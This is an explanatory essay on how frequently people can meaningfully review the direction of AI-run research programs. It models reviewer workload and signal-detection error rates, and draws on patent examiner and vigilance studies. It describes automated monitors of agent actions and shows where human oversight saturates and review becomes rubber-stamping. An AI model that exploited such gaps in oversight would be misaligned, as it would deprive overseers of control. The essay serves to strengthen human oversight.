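# How Often People Can Review the Direction of AI Research Before Approval Becomes a Formality

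## What is a direction review, and why would AI research need more of them?

A direction review is a person's decision to continue, change or stop a research program, based on its goals, plans and results so far. Research organizations held such reviews long before AI. For example, a funder reads a progress report before releasing the second year's money, and a company's research board hears from each team every quarter. These reviews matter more when AI systems do the research, because the people in charge no longer run the experiments themselves and a review may be their main chance to redirect the work. Here, a program is a line of research carried out mainly by AI systems towards a goal that people have set or approved. The time between two direction reviews of the same program is the review interval, written T.

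If AI speeds up research, the obvious response is to shorten T, but a person can carefully examine only so many programs, and someone who has to give approval every few days may start to give it out of habit. How short T can get before that happens is an open question, and it matters in practice to the few companies whose AI systems already do a good deal of their research.

### One program under review

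In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a project that shows what such a program looks like. It gave a group of AI agents (AI systems that work through long tasks on their own) an open problem in AI safety: can a weaker model reliably supervise a stronger one? The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report on the automation of the company's own research, describes the scoring. The floor was how well the weak supervisor would do alone. The ceiling was how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. A method's score was the share of the gap that it closed:

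score = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another. People did little beyond choosing the problem and writing the scoring rubric.

Suppose a person ran a direction review at the 400-hour mark. The reviewer would receive a few pages with realistic contents based on the project: the goal as people approved it, the methods the agents tried and dropped, a curve of the score (which has reached, say, 70%), the money spent, and a plan to spend the next 400 hours refining the best method until the score stops rising.

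In a direction review, the reviewer first asks whether the goal is still right. The score is a good stand-in for the real aim only as long as a method that works on smaller models also works on the large ones that companies deploy. The reviewer also asks whether the results are trustworthy. A jump from 30% to 70% overnight might come from a good idea or from correct answers that leaked into the training data, so the reviewer needs to know whether anyone has checked. The reviewer then decides whether to continue with the plan, change it, or stop.

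A reviewer with a real objection might say that before the agents spend another 400 hours on the score, they should try the best method on a much larger model, and if most of the gain disappears, drop it and look for one that scales. This objection identifies a fault in the direction and includes a test that would settle the question, and it changes what the agents do the next morning. Asking for error bars on the chart is also reasonable, but it wouldn't change the program's direction. The actual result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the objection would have been a good one, though that is easier to see in hindsight than it was at hour 400.

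An output review checks one product of the research, such as a code change, an experiment or a paper. In the same project, it would mean reading the code of one experiment, rerunning it, and comparing the reported figure with the logs. Every output could pass such a check while the program as a whole headed toward a method that is useless outside the test. A sound program can also contain a buggy script. Still, the two kinds of review depend on each other. A direction reviewer who asks whether the results are trustworthy is mostly asking what the output reviews found, and can only guess if nobody did any.

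### Why the human role is moving towards direction

Output review has come under strain first. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and by May Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged. Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was about four times as much output as without AI, which the company also thought somewhat high. But the quantity of code strains reviewers whatever the code is worth. Anthropic found that human code review had become a new bottleneck, and compared this to Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit its overall speed.

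By the autumn, people in engineering and research at Anthropic could not have read everything their AI agents produced. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026), the software engineer Lorin Hochstein cited the study's estimate that a person in engineering and research, reading 250 words a minute, would need 424 hours to read one week of their agents' output, and a week has only 168 hours. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (2026) that 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions was spent waiting for a person's input. Whether that waiting is a loss depends on how much the company gains from keeping its agents busy, which Hochstein noted the study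 did not address.

Automated systems now do much of the checking. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an automated monitor at Anthropic screens agents' actions before they take effect, and a second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a person. This monitoring is only one kind of output review, since it looks for dangerous behavior rather than mediocre science, but the proportion gives an idea of how few individual outputs people now check.

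People still choose the direction of AI research. Anthropic wrote that people remained better at picking problems worth working on, telling reliable results from doubtful ones, and seeing when to give up an approach. A direction review covers nearly the same judgments. OpenAI described a similar division of work. In September 2026, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI's research organization logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labor,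 yet agents rarely did high-level planning.

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research AI leads. Its index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects the course and approves the outputs. Mint reported that Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, and had not reached full autonomy in any area the company measured. The index is a prototype that Anthropic itself built from Slack messages and other internal records, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

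That may change. Anthropic's researchers took 129 moments from real research sessions when a human researcher had gone off on a detour. They showed Claude models only the work up to that point and had another Claude judge whether the model's or the human's next step was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the human's choice 51% of the time, and by April 2026 the figure was 64%. But Anthropic had picked moments when the person did badly. In a second set of 127 moments, where the person's move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. These were also small decisions about what to try next. Whether a program deserves another three months is a larger question, and the answer depends partly on what people want from the research, which better forecasting can't settle. Someone who expects AI to acquire good research judgement soon could therefore still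 want people to hold direction reviews, though more to keep control than to improve accuracy.

### From research speed to review frequency

Suppose people want the same amount of progress, P, between reviews as they had before AI sped up research. If research moves at speed v, measured in progress per year, they need v / P reviews a year. The interval between reviews is T = P / v, so doubling the speed halves the interval. If a program with quarterly reviews becomes s times as fast, it needs 4s reviews a year, or one every 91/s days.

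| Speed, compared with the old pace | Direction reviews a year | Days between reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 91 |
| 1.9 | 7.6 | 48 |
| 4 | 16 | 23 |
| 10 | 40 | 9 |

The tenfold speedup in the last row is illustrative. It would turn quarterly reviews into 40 a year for each program, or about one every nine days. The 1.9 comes from measurements by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, which spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores of the company's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That range would turn four reviews a year into six to eleven, which sounds manageable. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them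 about twelve times as productive, and a program that actually sped up that much would need a review almost every week.

The gap between 1.9 and 12 shows how much the estimate depends on what one counts as speed. Benchmark scores track the company's models as a whole, and a single program may progress much faster or slower. Self-reports tend to run high. The public evidence is also thin in places. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its main conclusions. For now, 1.9 is the best figure to use for a whole company, and the tenfold case is a plausible worry about particular programs. The weak-to-strong project was already too fast for quarterly reviews. Ten agents working around the clock would log 800 hours in less than four days, so a program of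 that size could begin and end between two reviews without anyone reviewing its direction.

Instead of holding P constant, a lab could keep its quarterly reviews and accept more progress between them. At ten times the speed, each review would then cover two and a half years of work at the old pace. If a program goes wrong at a random moment, it continues for half an interval on average before the next review. With quarterly reviews, that is about fifteen months of old-pace work in the wrong direction, compared with five months for monthly reviews and six or seven weeks for the nine-day schedule. These figures assume that the next review catches the problem, which may well become less likely as reviews become more frequent.

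Which of these a lab should choose depends on how much harm the misdirected work does. If it wastes $18,000 of compute and nothing else builds on it, fifteen months of work at the old pace is a small loss. A flawed training method used in a new model is more serious, because fixing it means retraining the model, and people may never detect the flaw, as Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) pointed out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. The case for more frequent review is therefore strongest for programs whose results other projects quickly build on.

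### Rubber-stamping and wrong approvals

Forty reviews a year do no good if the reviewer just signs. Rubber-stamping means approving a plan without an examination that could have led to a different decision. A reviewer is not rubber-stamping if they would have noticed and objected to a bad plan. Someone may approve forty plans in a row because all forty were sound, or approve one quickly because they know the program well. The approval rate alone therefore cannot show whether a reviewer is rubber-stamping.

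Bodkin and colleagues argued that approving AI-written output without understanding it is meaningless, and noted that a person can meet the definition of "leads", which involves supervising and approving, without understanding the work. They proposed that independent auditors select a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who must explain it without AI assistance, much as in a thesis defense. If they can't explain it adequately, development of that piece stops until they can. These audits would catch a reviewer who knows too little to object, but not a team that can explain every part of its program and has never asked whether the program is worth running.

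Reviewers also need the power to act on what they understand. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) concluded from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that effective oversight of AI agents requires knowledge of what the system can do, enough visibility into what it does, meaningful control over it, and timely intervention. A direction reviewer can lack any of these. One who sees only a summary that the agents wrote doesn't see enough of the work, and one whose company has already promised the result to a customer may lack control. The laboratory used agents under day-to-day supervision, but the four conditions don't seem specific to that setting.

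Even a careful reviewer will make mistakes, which signal detection theory can help sort. The "signal" here is a direction that someone should challenge. Challenging it is a hit, and approving it is a miss, or wrong approval. Challenging a sound direction is a false alarm, and approving one is a correct pass. The reviewer's sensitivity and criterion determine how often each outcome occurs. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is how well the reviewer can tell problem cases from sound ones. The criterion is how much evidence the reviewer wants before reporting a problem.

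In the standard model, each program leaves the reviewer with an impression of how worrying it is, which can be given as a number. For sound programs these numbers follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1; for problem programs the same curve sits d′ further to the right. The reviewer objects whenever the number exceeds a threshold c, which is the criterion. With Φ(z) as the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z:

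hit rate = Φ(d′ − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−c)

Suppose that four of the 40 reviews in the example above concern a direction that someone should challenge, a prevalence of 10%. The first two reviewers below have the same sensitivity, d′ = 1.5, and differ only in their criterion. The third approves everything without reading it. The figures are averages, so some are fractions.

| Reviewer | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct passes | Right decisions out of 40 |
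|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects readily (c = 1) | 2.8 | 1.2 | 5.7 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| Objects reluctantly (c = 2) | 1.2 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 35.2 | 36.4 |
| Approves everything unread | 0 | 4 | 0 | 36 | 36 |

The person who approves everything without reading it is right 36 times out of 40, more often than the reviewer who objects readily. Judging reviewers by their share of right decisions would therefore reward approval without reading. That measure ignores the different consequences of each error. A false alarm may lead to a few days of argument and an extra experiment, or end a good program if the reviewer stops it outright. A miss lets a bad program run for at least one more interval.

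The table also distinguishes two ways a reviewer can come to approve too much. A tired or rushed reviewer may become less able to tell good plans from bad, which is a loss of sensitivity. A reviewer may also see problems as clearly as before but want stronger evidence before objecting, which is a shift of criterion, like the move from the first row to the second. More time and better material should help with a loss of sensitivity, but they will do little for a reviewer whose criterion has shifted because they have learned that objections are unwelcome.

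Reviewers' accuracy is harder to measure for research directions than in a laboratory, where the experimenter plants the signals and knows which cases contain one. A wrong approval may take months to show, if it ever does. Once a reviewer stops a program, nobody finds out whether it would have worked, so stopping a bad program (a hit) and stopping a good one (a false alarm) can look the same in the records. Many directions are also somewhat worse than an alternative that no one proposed, without being clearly sound or mistaken. To measure its reviewers' sensitivity, an organization would have to slip in some plans it already knew to be bad, because past decisions alone would not be enough.

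## How many direction reviews can one person do properly?

To judge a program, a reviewer first has to recall its goal, what the agents had tried by the last review, and why the plan looked sensible at the time. They then examine what is new, question the agents or the people who work with them, and decide whether to continue, change or stop. In the weak-to-strong project, someone returning at hour 400 would have to remember how the scoring worked and which methods the agents had already dropped.

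A shorter interval cuts some of this work but not all of it. If reviews come twice as often, each covers half as much new research, but the reviewer still has to get back into the program every time. The time this takes is the context cost, written a. The rest of the review grows with the amount of new work, and b stands for the hours of examining, questioning and deciding that one week of a program's work requires. (Even an uneventful week calls for a decision, so counting decisions in b makes frequent reviews look slightly cheaper than they are.) After T weeks, a full review takes a + bT hours. Someone responsible for N programs holds N/T reviews a week, which gives a weekly load of

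(N/T) × (a + bT) = N(a/T + b) hours

### Six programs and twelve hours a week

Suppose one person is responsible for six programs and can spend 12 hours a week reviewing them. In each review, they need 1.5 hours to get back up to speed on the program and half an hour to examine each week of its work. These numbers are all assumptions, chosen partly to make the arithmetic easy.

| Reviews of each program | Reviews a week | Time a full review needs | Hours needed a week | Time available per review |
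|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every four weeks | 1.5 | 3.5 hours | 5.25 | 8 hours |
| Every two weeks | 3 | 2.5 hours | 7.5 | 4 hours |
| Weekly | 6 | 2 hours | 12 | 2 hours |
| Twice a week | 12 | 1.75 hours | 21 | 1 hour |
| Five times a week | 30 | 1.6 hours | 48 | 24 minutes |

Reviewing each program once a week takes 12 hours, which is exactly the time the reviewer has. Reviewing each one twice a week takes 21 hours, so the reviewer has one hour for each review that needs 1.75. Five reviews a week of each program take 48 hours, and the reviewer has 24 minutes for each review that needs 1.6 hours. On both of these busier schedules, the reviewer has less time per review than it takes just to recall the program's context, so a reviewer who did that properly would run out of time before reaching anything new.

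The number of full reviews that fit into 12 hours is 12 / (a + bT). That comes to six with weekly reviews, just under seven with twice-weekly ones and seven and a half with five a week. It can't exceed 12 / 1.5 = 8, however little new work each review covers. On these assumptions, one person can properly do only six to eight frequent reviews a week, even if 30 are scheduled and the reviewer is as sharp in the twelfth hour as in the first.

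A reviewer on a twice-weekly schedule could fully examine the work at every second review. Each full review would cover a week of work and take two hours, so six would fill the 12 hours and leave no time for the other six approvals. This would amount to a weekly schedule with six extra signatures.

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) models the same problem in scientific publishing. It defines verification pressure as the rate at which claims arrive, times the effort of checking one, divided by the community's capacity for checking. Reviewers can check everything until the pressure passes 1, after which the share of claims that get a real check is one divided by the pressure. For the six programs, the pressure is 21/12 = 1.75 with twice-weekly reviews and 4 with five a week, so the reviewer could do 57% or 25% of the scheduled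 reviews in full. The formula for this share is an assumption about how capacity works, not a measurement, but it's hard to see how the share could be much higher.

### Faster research leaves less time for context

If research speeds up, each week brings more to examine. In the simplest case, a program that runs s times as fast needs s times as much examination per calendar week, so b becomes sb. With H hours available a week, the shortest interval that still allows full reviews is

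T = a / (H/N − sb)

For the six programs this is 1.5 / (2 − 0.5s) weeks.

| Research speed | Interval that keeps progress between reviews constant | Shortest interval with full reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 week | 1 week |
| 2 | half a week | 1.5 weeks |
| 3 | a third of a week | 3 weeks |
| 4 | a quarter of a week | none |

At four times the speed, examining the new work takes 6 × 2 = 12 hours and leaves no time for context, so no interval allows full examination. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene as one of the failures of systems with many agents. In this example, oversight saturates at a fourfold speedup, but the reviewer falls behind well before that. When research doubles in speed, keeping the amount of progress between reviews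 constant requires twice as many reviews, but the reviewer has time for only two thirds as many as before.

Examination time may grow more slowly than research does. Much of the extra work could be repeated runs that add one line to a summary, and a reviewer can read a curve with 400 points as quickly as one with 100. But a direction reviewer mainly needs to examine turning points, such as the decision to drop a method, and a faster program reaches those sooner. If b only doubled when research became four times as fast, the reviewer could still examine everything every week and a half.

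### How long does expert judgement take?

Two hours for a weekly review is short compared with what experts spend on similar judgements. US patent examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application, according to Frakes and Wasserman's *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017). Those hours cover reading the application, searching for earlier inventions, writing a rejection, answering the applicant's arguments and often interviewing the applicant's attorney.

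In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists who knew the subfields rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the evidence supported it. This took 469 hours, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism and 5.7 hours per paper. Human and AI reviewers had already written the criticisms, so these hours don't include the time needed to find them.

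If a direction review took 5.7 hours, 12 hours a week would cover two programs instead of six. But the patent examiners and the scientists in this study were seeing each invention or paper for the first time, so their hours include learning what it was about. A direction reviewer returns to the same program, so the comparison fits a first review better than later ones.

The assumed half hour for a week of new work also looks low. A reviewer reading 250 words a minute would get through 7,500 words in that time. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure of roughly 3,200 words for a single task that a user gives Claude, so the reviewer could read the raw output of two or three tasks, with no time left for questions. In practice, b has to be time spent on summaries and a few selected details.

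Evidence on how long it takes to regain context comes mostly from programmers. Parnin and Rugaber's *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks* analyzed about 10,000 recorded sessions of 85 programmers, counting a new session after any break of 15 minutes or more. Programmers made their first edit within a minute of coming back in 10% of sessions, but took more than half an hour in about 30%. Parnin and Rugaber thought the programmers in the slowest sessions may have been debugging, in which case not all of this time went on remembering. Resuming also took longer when the context was more scattered. Among programmers who returned to the code they had last edited, 35% of those who went straight to it made an edit within a minute, compared with 16% of those who looked elsewhere first.

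These people were returning to code they had worked on themselves, often on the same day. A direction reviewer returns after days to work that agents did, and the program's history is spread over plans, charts and logs. An hour and a half is a guess, but half an hour is already common in the easier case of returning to one's own recent work.

The weakest assumption in the example is that a, the time needed to regain context, stays the same at every interval. Someone who looked at a program yesterday remembers more of it than someone who last saw it a month ago. But for full reviews to fit into the 12 hours, a would have to fall in proportion to the interval, to at most 1.5T hours. That is 45 minutes with two reviews of each program a week and 18 minutes with five. Forty-five minutes seems possible after three or four days. Eighteen minutes seems doubtful even after one day, because the reviewer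 has worked on five other programs in between.

Organizations can also reduce the effort of regaining context. In *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, DeLine and Parnin (2010) surveyed 371 programmers and found that they relied heavily on notes to pick up interrupted work. A direction reviewer could end each review by writing down what they expect to happen next and what would change their mind. Parnin and Rugaber noted that people have less to recall when they stopped after finishing a subtask, which is a reason to hold reviews at milestones.

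Software support has had mixed results. Long and colleagues built a tool that gives developers a planning screen, logs and a dashboard of their coding agents. In a trial, 16 developers worked both with and without the tool. With it, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate, supervised an average of one more agent at their peak, and reported that they recovered context more easily. They didn't report significantly more control, or more success in redirecting the agents. The trial was small and the tasks were short. Still, redirecting the work is the purpose of a direction review, so a good dashboard may reduce a while leaving b roughly unchanged.

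### What research on robot operators adds

Robotics researchers have studied a similar question for more than twenty years: how many robots can one person supervise? They call the answer fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculated it from neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction effort (IE), roughly the time an operator needs to get it going again:

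fan-out = (NT + IE) / IE

If a robot needs one minute of attention and then works alone for nine, one operator can keep ten of them busy. The load formula works the same way. In each interval the reviewer has HT hours and each program takes a + bT hours, so one reviewer can handle HT / (a + bT) programs. With weekly reviews, that is 12 / 2 = 6.

Operators rarely reach the number the formula gives. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood replaced neglect time with the time a robot stays active, and split the operator's work into choosing which robot needs help, switching context, solving the problem and giving the command. Choosing and switching should take longer as the number of robots grows. Olsen and Wood also described a plateau, where a team achieves more with each added robot until the operator's attention is used up, after which another robot adds nothing or even makes things worse. If research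 programs behave the same way, a rises with N, and someone with twelve programs needs longer to get back into each than someone with six.

Waiting lowers the number further. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added it to the formula and tested the change in a simulation where operators supervised four military drones. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. With IT for the interaction time and WT for the waiting time, their formula is

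fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

In the ten-robot example, an average wait of two minutes would cut the number of robots one operator could handle from ten to four. In the simulation, Cummings and Mitchell found that waiting times reduced predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators didn't notice problems. Even in a highly automated mode that should have removed most of the queues, capacity fell by 36%.

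They also cited several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. If a reviewer could use only 70% of the 12 hours, or 8.4 hours, they could fully review the six programs about every 12 days instead of every week. The 70% threshold comes from work where problems arrive unpredictably and operators need spare time to handle them. Direction reviews can be scheduled, so a reviewer probably needs less spare time than that, unless the agents also send urgent questions between reviews.

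The formula fits research only partly, because neglect time is hard to know. An operator can see that a robot has stopped, but a misdirected research program keeps producing results, and its score may even rise. Olsen and Goodrich described a version of this problem in which a robot closes in on its target quickly while heading into a dead end that it will have to back out of. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) presents a better model that separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long the operator thinks it can. The two most common earlier models overestimated fan-out, and the actual number fell further below its upper limit as the gap between the operator's estimate and the robot's ability grew. Nobody has a good estimate of how long a new line of research can safely run without a review.

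Leaving a program alone for longer also saves less time than leaving a robot alone for longer. The robot operator deals with the current problem without studying the route so far, so doubling the neglect time nearly doubles fan-out. The direction reviewer, however, has to examine the work done since the last review. Extending the interval from one week to two raises the number of programs that fit into 12 hours from 6 to 9.6. Even with very long intervals, the number can't pass 12 / 0.5 = 24, because each week of work adds half an hour to the review.

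People who supervise coding agents are a closer comparison. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers with extensive experience of running agents in parallel. Most ran two to four sessions at once, most commonly three. The most each had ever tried was between three and eight, except for one developer who could hand out small, isolated issues across 20 sessions. The developers missed requests for input, lost track of which session was doing what, and struggled to recover context after interruptions. These sessions needed attention far more often than a research program would, so a direction reviewer can probably handle more than three. But research programs usually aren't small and separate like the tasks in the 20 sessions.

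### What happens when experts get less time

A reviewer who has one hour for a review that needs 1.75 hours still has to make a decision. Patent examiners' work shows what decisions made in too little time can look like. The US Patent Office sets the hours an examiner gets for each application based on the technology and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts those hours by roughly 10% to 15%. For patent applications on artificial intelligence, an examiner at grade 7 gets 45.1 hours and one at grade 14 gets 23.4.

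This gave Frakes and Wasserman something close to an experiment. They followed about 9,000 examiners through nearly 1.2 million decisions and compared each examiner's decisions across grades. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technology group, so promoted examiners don't start getting easier cases. Promotions also come at different points in examiners' careers, which helps separate the effect of promotion from that of experience.

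Examiners granted a larger share of applications after each promotion. From grade 7 to grade 14, their time per application fell by about half, and the share they granted rose by 10 to 19 percentage points, depending on how the analysis accounts for experience. The overall grant rate in the data was 68%. Frakes and Wasserman estimated that if every examiner had as much time as those at grade 7, the patent office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year.

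The extra patents seem to have been weaker. Many inventors also apply in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices have broadly similar rules but spend more resources on each application. Patents that examiners granted at grade 14 were 7 percentage points (about 16%) less likely to succeed at both foreign offices than those they granted at grade 7. This is a rough test of quality, since the foreign offices also make mistakes.

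The examiners' work changed as one would expect from people short of time. Rejecting an invention as obvious takes longer than rejecting it on other grounds, because the examiner often has to piece together several earlier sources. After promotions, these rejections made up a smaller share of the total. Examiners also contributed a smaller share of the earlier work cited in the final patents, which suggests they searched less.

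Lighter supervision is another possible explanation. Examiners gain the right to sign off some decisions alone shortly before grade 14, and all of them at that grade. But grant rates had already risen with earlier promotions, which didn't formally change supervision. Frakes and Wasserman acknowledged that supervisors may have relaxed informally, but thought lack of time more likely, partly because the most time-consuming kind of rejection declined most. Grant rates also gradually fell again the longer an examiner stayed at one grade, perhaps because examiners learned to work with fewer hours. Relaxed supervision would explain that only if supervisors later became stricter again. Direction reviewers on a tight schedule might likewise regain some of the thoroughness they lose at first.

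The default also mattered, because US law presumes that an invention deserves a patent. An examiner who can't set out reasons for a rejection in the available time must grant the patent. A direction review works the same way when a program continues unless someone objects. If agents instead had to stop until a reviewer gave reasons to continue, programs would sit idle when reviewers ran short of time, but there would be fewer wrong approvals.

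For the six programs, going from weekly to twice-weekly reviews leaves the reviewer 43% short of the time each review needs, which is similar to the cut patent examiners experienced over a career. Reviewing five times a week leaves the reviewer 75% short, far beyond the range of the patent data. The size of the effect won't carry over, because examiners apply a legal standard to a finished application, while a direction reviewer makes a forecast about unfinished work. But less time probably still leads to more approvals wherever approving takes less justification than objecting. More frequent reviews also give the reviewer more chances to catch a problem, and whether that makes up for the weaker reviews needs a separate calculation.

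### What more reviewers can and can't solve

An organization that wants more reviews can assign more people to them. If it keeps the amount of progress between reviews constant, the review load grows in proportion to research speed, because a/T and b both rise by a factor of s. Six programs at ten times the speed would need 120 hours of review a week, or ten people with 12 hours each. At a speedup of 1.9, METR's estimate for Anthropic as a whole, they would need about 23 hours a week, which two people could cover.

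Adding a reviewer works best when the reviewers divide up the programs. Two people with three programs each could review every program twice a week, spending 10.5 hours a week apiece. If research moved four times as fast, one reviewer could never keep up, but two could still review every program about every five days. Each program still has only one reviewer, so two people don't have to learn the same context.

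Putting two people on the same program takes much more time, because each of them needs the context. If both cover all six programs every week and split the new work, they need 6 × (2 × 1.5 + 0.5) = 21 hours in total, only three fewer than if each examined everything alone. The second opinion can be worth having. In Kim and colleagues' data, a second human reviewer of a paper raised only about 26% of the points that the first had raised. Two reviewers are likely to catch more than one would, but they can't hold reviews any more often.

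A reviewer's first review of a program may take many hours because they have no earlier understanding of it to update. Each time the person responsible changes, the new reviewer has to put in those hours too. Comprehension audits, in which people explain a program without AI help, would take up some of the same reviewing time.

Dividing up the programs also leaves nobody who knows all of them. Someone still has to decide which of the six should get more computing power, or notice that two of them rely on the same flawed measurement. A research lead making those judgements every week would spend nine hours a week getting back into the six programs before examining any new work, and hiring more reviewers would not reduce that time.

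## Does judgement get worse over a run of reviews?

The load formula counts every hour of reviewing as equally good. If people's judgement gets worse as they go along, one person can properly do fewer reviews than the formula gives. Psychologists have studied this kind of decline since the 1940s in people who watch for rare signals, such as radar operators. More recently, researchers have looked for it in judges, doctors and nurses, who make one considered decision after another. Those jobs have more in common with direction review, but the findings about them conflict.

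### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British radar operators missed German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the laboratory task he devised to imitate their job. For two hours, observers watched a clock hand move in regular steps and reported when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. The share of double jumps they caught dropped steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals as people spend longer watching for them the vigilance decrement.

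*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on how well observers were doing could reduce or remove the decline in Mackworth's experiments. Urging observers to pay special attention made no difference.

Later experiments showed that the decline depends on features of the task, including how often sounds or images appear, whether or not they are signals (the "event rate"), and whether observers have to rely on memory. In a listening experiment in the 1970s, Raja Parasuraman played sounds 15 or 30 times a minute. Some people heard bursts of noise and listened for one that contained a tone, so each sound contained everything they needed to judge it (a "simultaneous" task). Others heard the same tone repeatedly and had to notice when it was slightly louder, which meant comparing it with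 the tone they remembered (a "successive" task). Over 45 minutes, people became less able to tell signals from other sounds only when they had to compare from memory at the faster rate.

In 1995 See and colleagues tested that pattern in a meta-analysis of 42 studies, with 138 experimental conditions between them. For each condition they took the fall in sensitivity from the first part of the session to the last and divided it by a measure of the random variation in the scores. The average was 0.71, which is a substantial decline, and the great majority of conditions showed one. Klein and Feltmate reproduce the averages by type of task, with the number of conditions in brackets:

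| Task | Low event rate | High event rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, sensory | 0.91 (7) | 0.74 (30) |
| Simultaneous, symbolic | 0.00 (1) | 0.47 (30) |
| Successive, sensory | 0.38 (15) | 0.72 (45) |
| Successive, symbolic | 0.78 (3) | 0.76 (5) |

"Sensory" signals are changes in something physical, such as loudness, while "symbolic" ones involve letters or digits. Parasuraman's rule didn't fit these results well, because sensitivity also fell in slow tasks and in tasks that needed no memory. A faster event rate made the decline much larger in simultaneous tasks with symbolic signals and in successive tasks with sensory signals, but slightly smaller in the other two rows.

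A direction reviewer compares a written plan with a remembered goal and sees few plans, so the bottom-left entry is the closest match. It shows a large decline, but it is based on three conditions, and the tasks are very different from research management. A symbolic task might be spotting a blurry zero among other blurry digits, and even Parasuraman's slow condition played a sound every four seconds.

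### Why people miss more as they go on

A reviewer who catches fewer problems late in the day may have become worse at telling flawed plans from sound ones (a loss of sensitivity), started to need more evidence before flagging a problem (a stricter criterion), or stopped looking properly at some of the plans. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that most vigilance studies report only the share of signals people detect, which isn't enough to distinguish a loss of sensitivity from a stricter criterion.

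The earlier example of 40 reviews, four of which cover directions that someone should challenge, shows why. The first row below describes the reviewer who objects readily, and the other rows show how that reviewer might change over a long day. The 20% loss of sensitivity in the second row is about what Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, found in a review of 1970s experiments where sensitivity had clearly fallen.

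| Reviewer | Hits out of 4 | False alarms out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh (d′ = 1.5, c = 1) | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Less able to tell plans apart (d′ = 1.2, c = 1) | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| Wants more evidence (d′ = 1.5, c = 1.3) | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Approves one plan in six unread | 2.3 | 4.8 |

After each change, the reviewer catches the same number of bad directions. Only the objections to sound programs differ. (In the version of the model that Skinner and Giesbrecht use, a loss of sensitivity raises false alarms instead of leaving them unchanged, which makes the contrast sharper.)

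Researchers have disagreed about why observers detect fewer signals over time since they first applied signal detection theory to the problem. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers became stricter about what they reported as a signal, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor concluded that they lost sensitivity. That same year, Jerison and Pickett suggested that observers were deciding whether to look at the display at all. By the late 1970s, Swets judged that a stricter criterion almost always explained at least part of the decline, and often all of it. Later, See and colleagues found losses of sensitivity in a wide range of tasks.

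Their result has a weakness, because observers in these experiments raise very few false alarms. Suppose someone reports 80% of the signals at the start of a session and 60% at the end, and reacts to 0.5% of the harmless events at the start. If only the criterion changed, the false-alarm rate should fall to just under 0.1%. Over 200 harmless events, that is a drop from one false alarm to none. Such a small change is easy to miss, and the calculated d′ then falls even though sensitivity has stayed the same.

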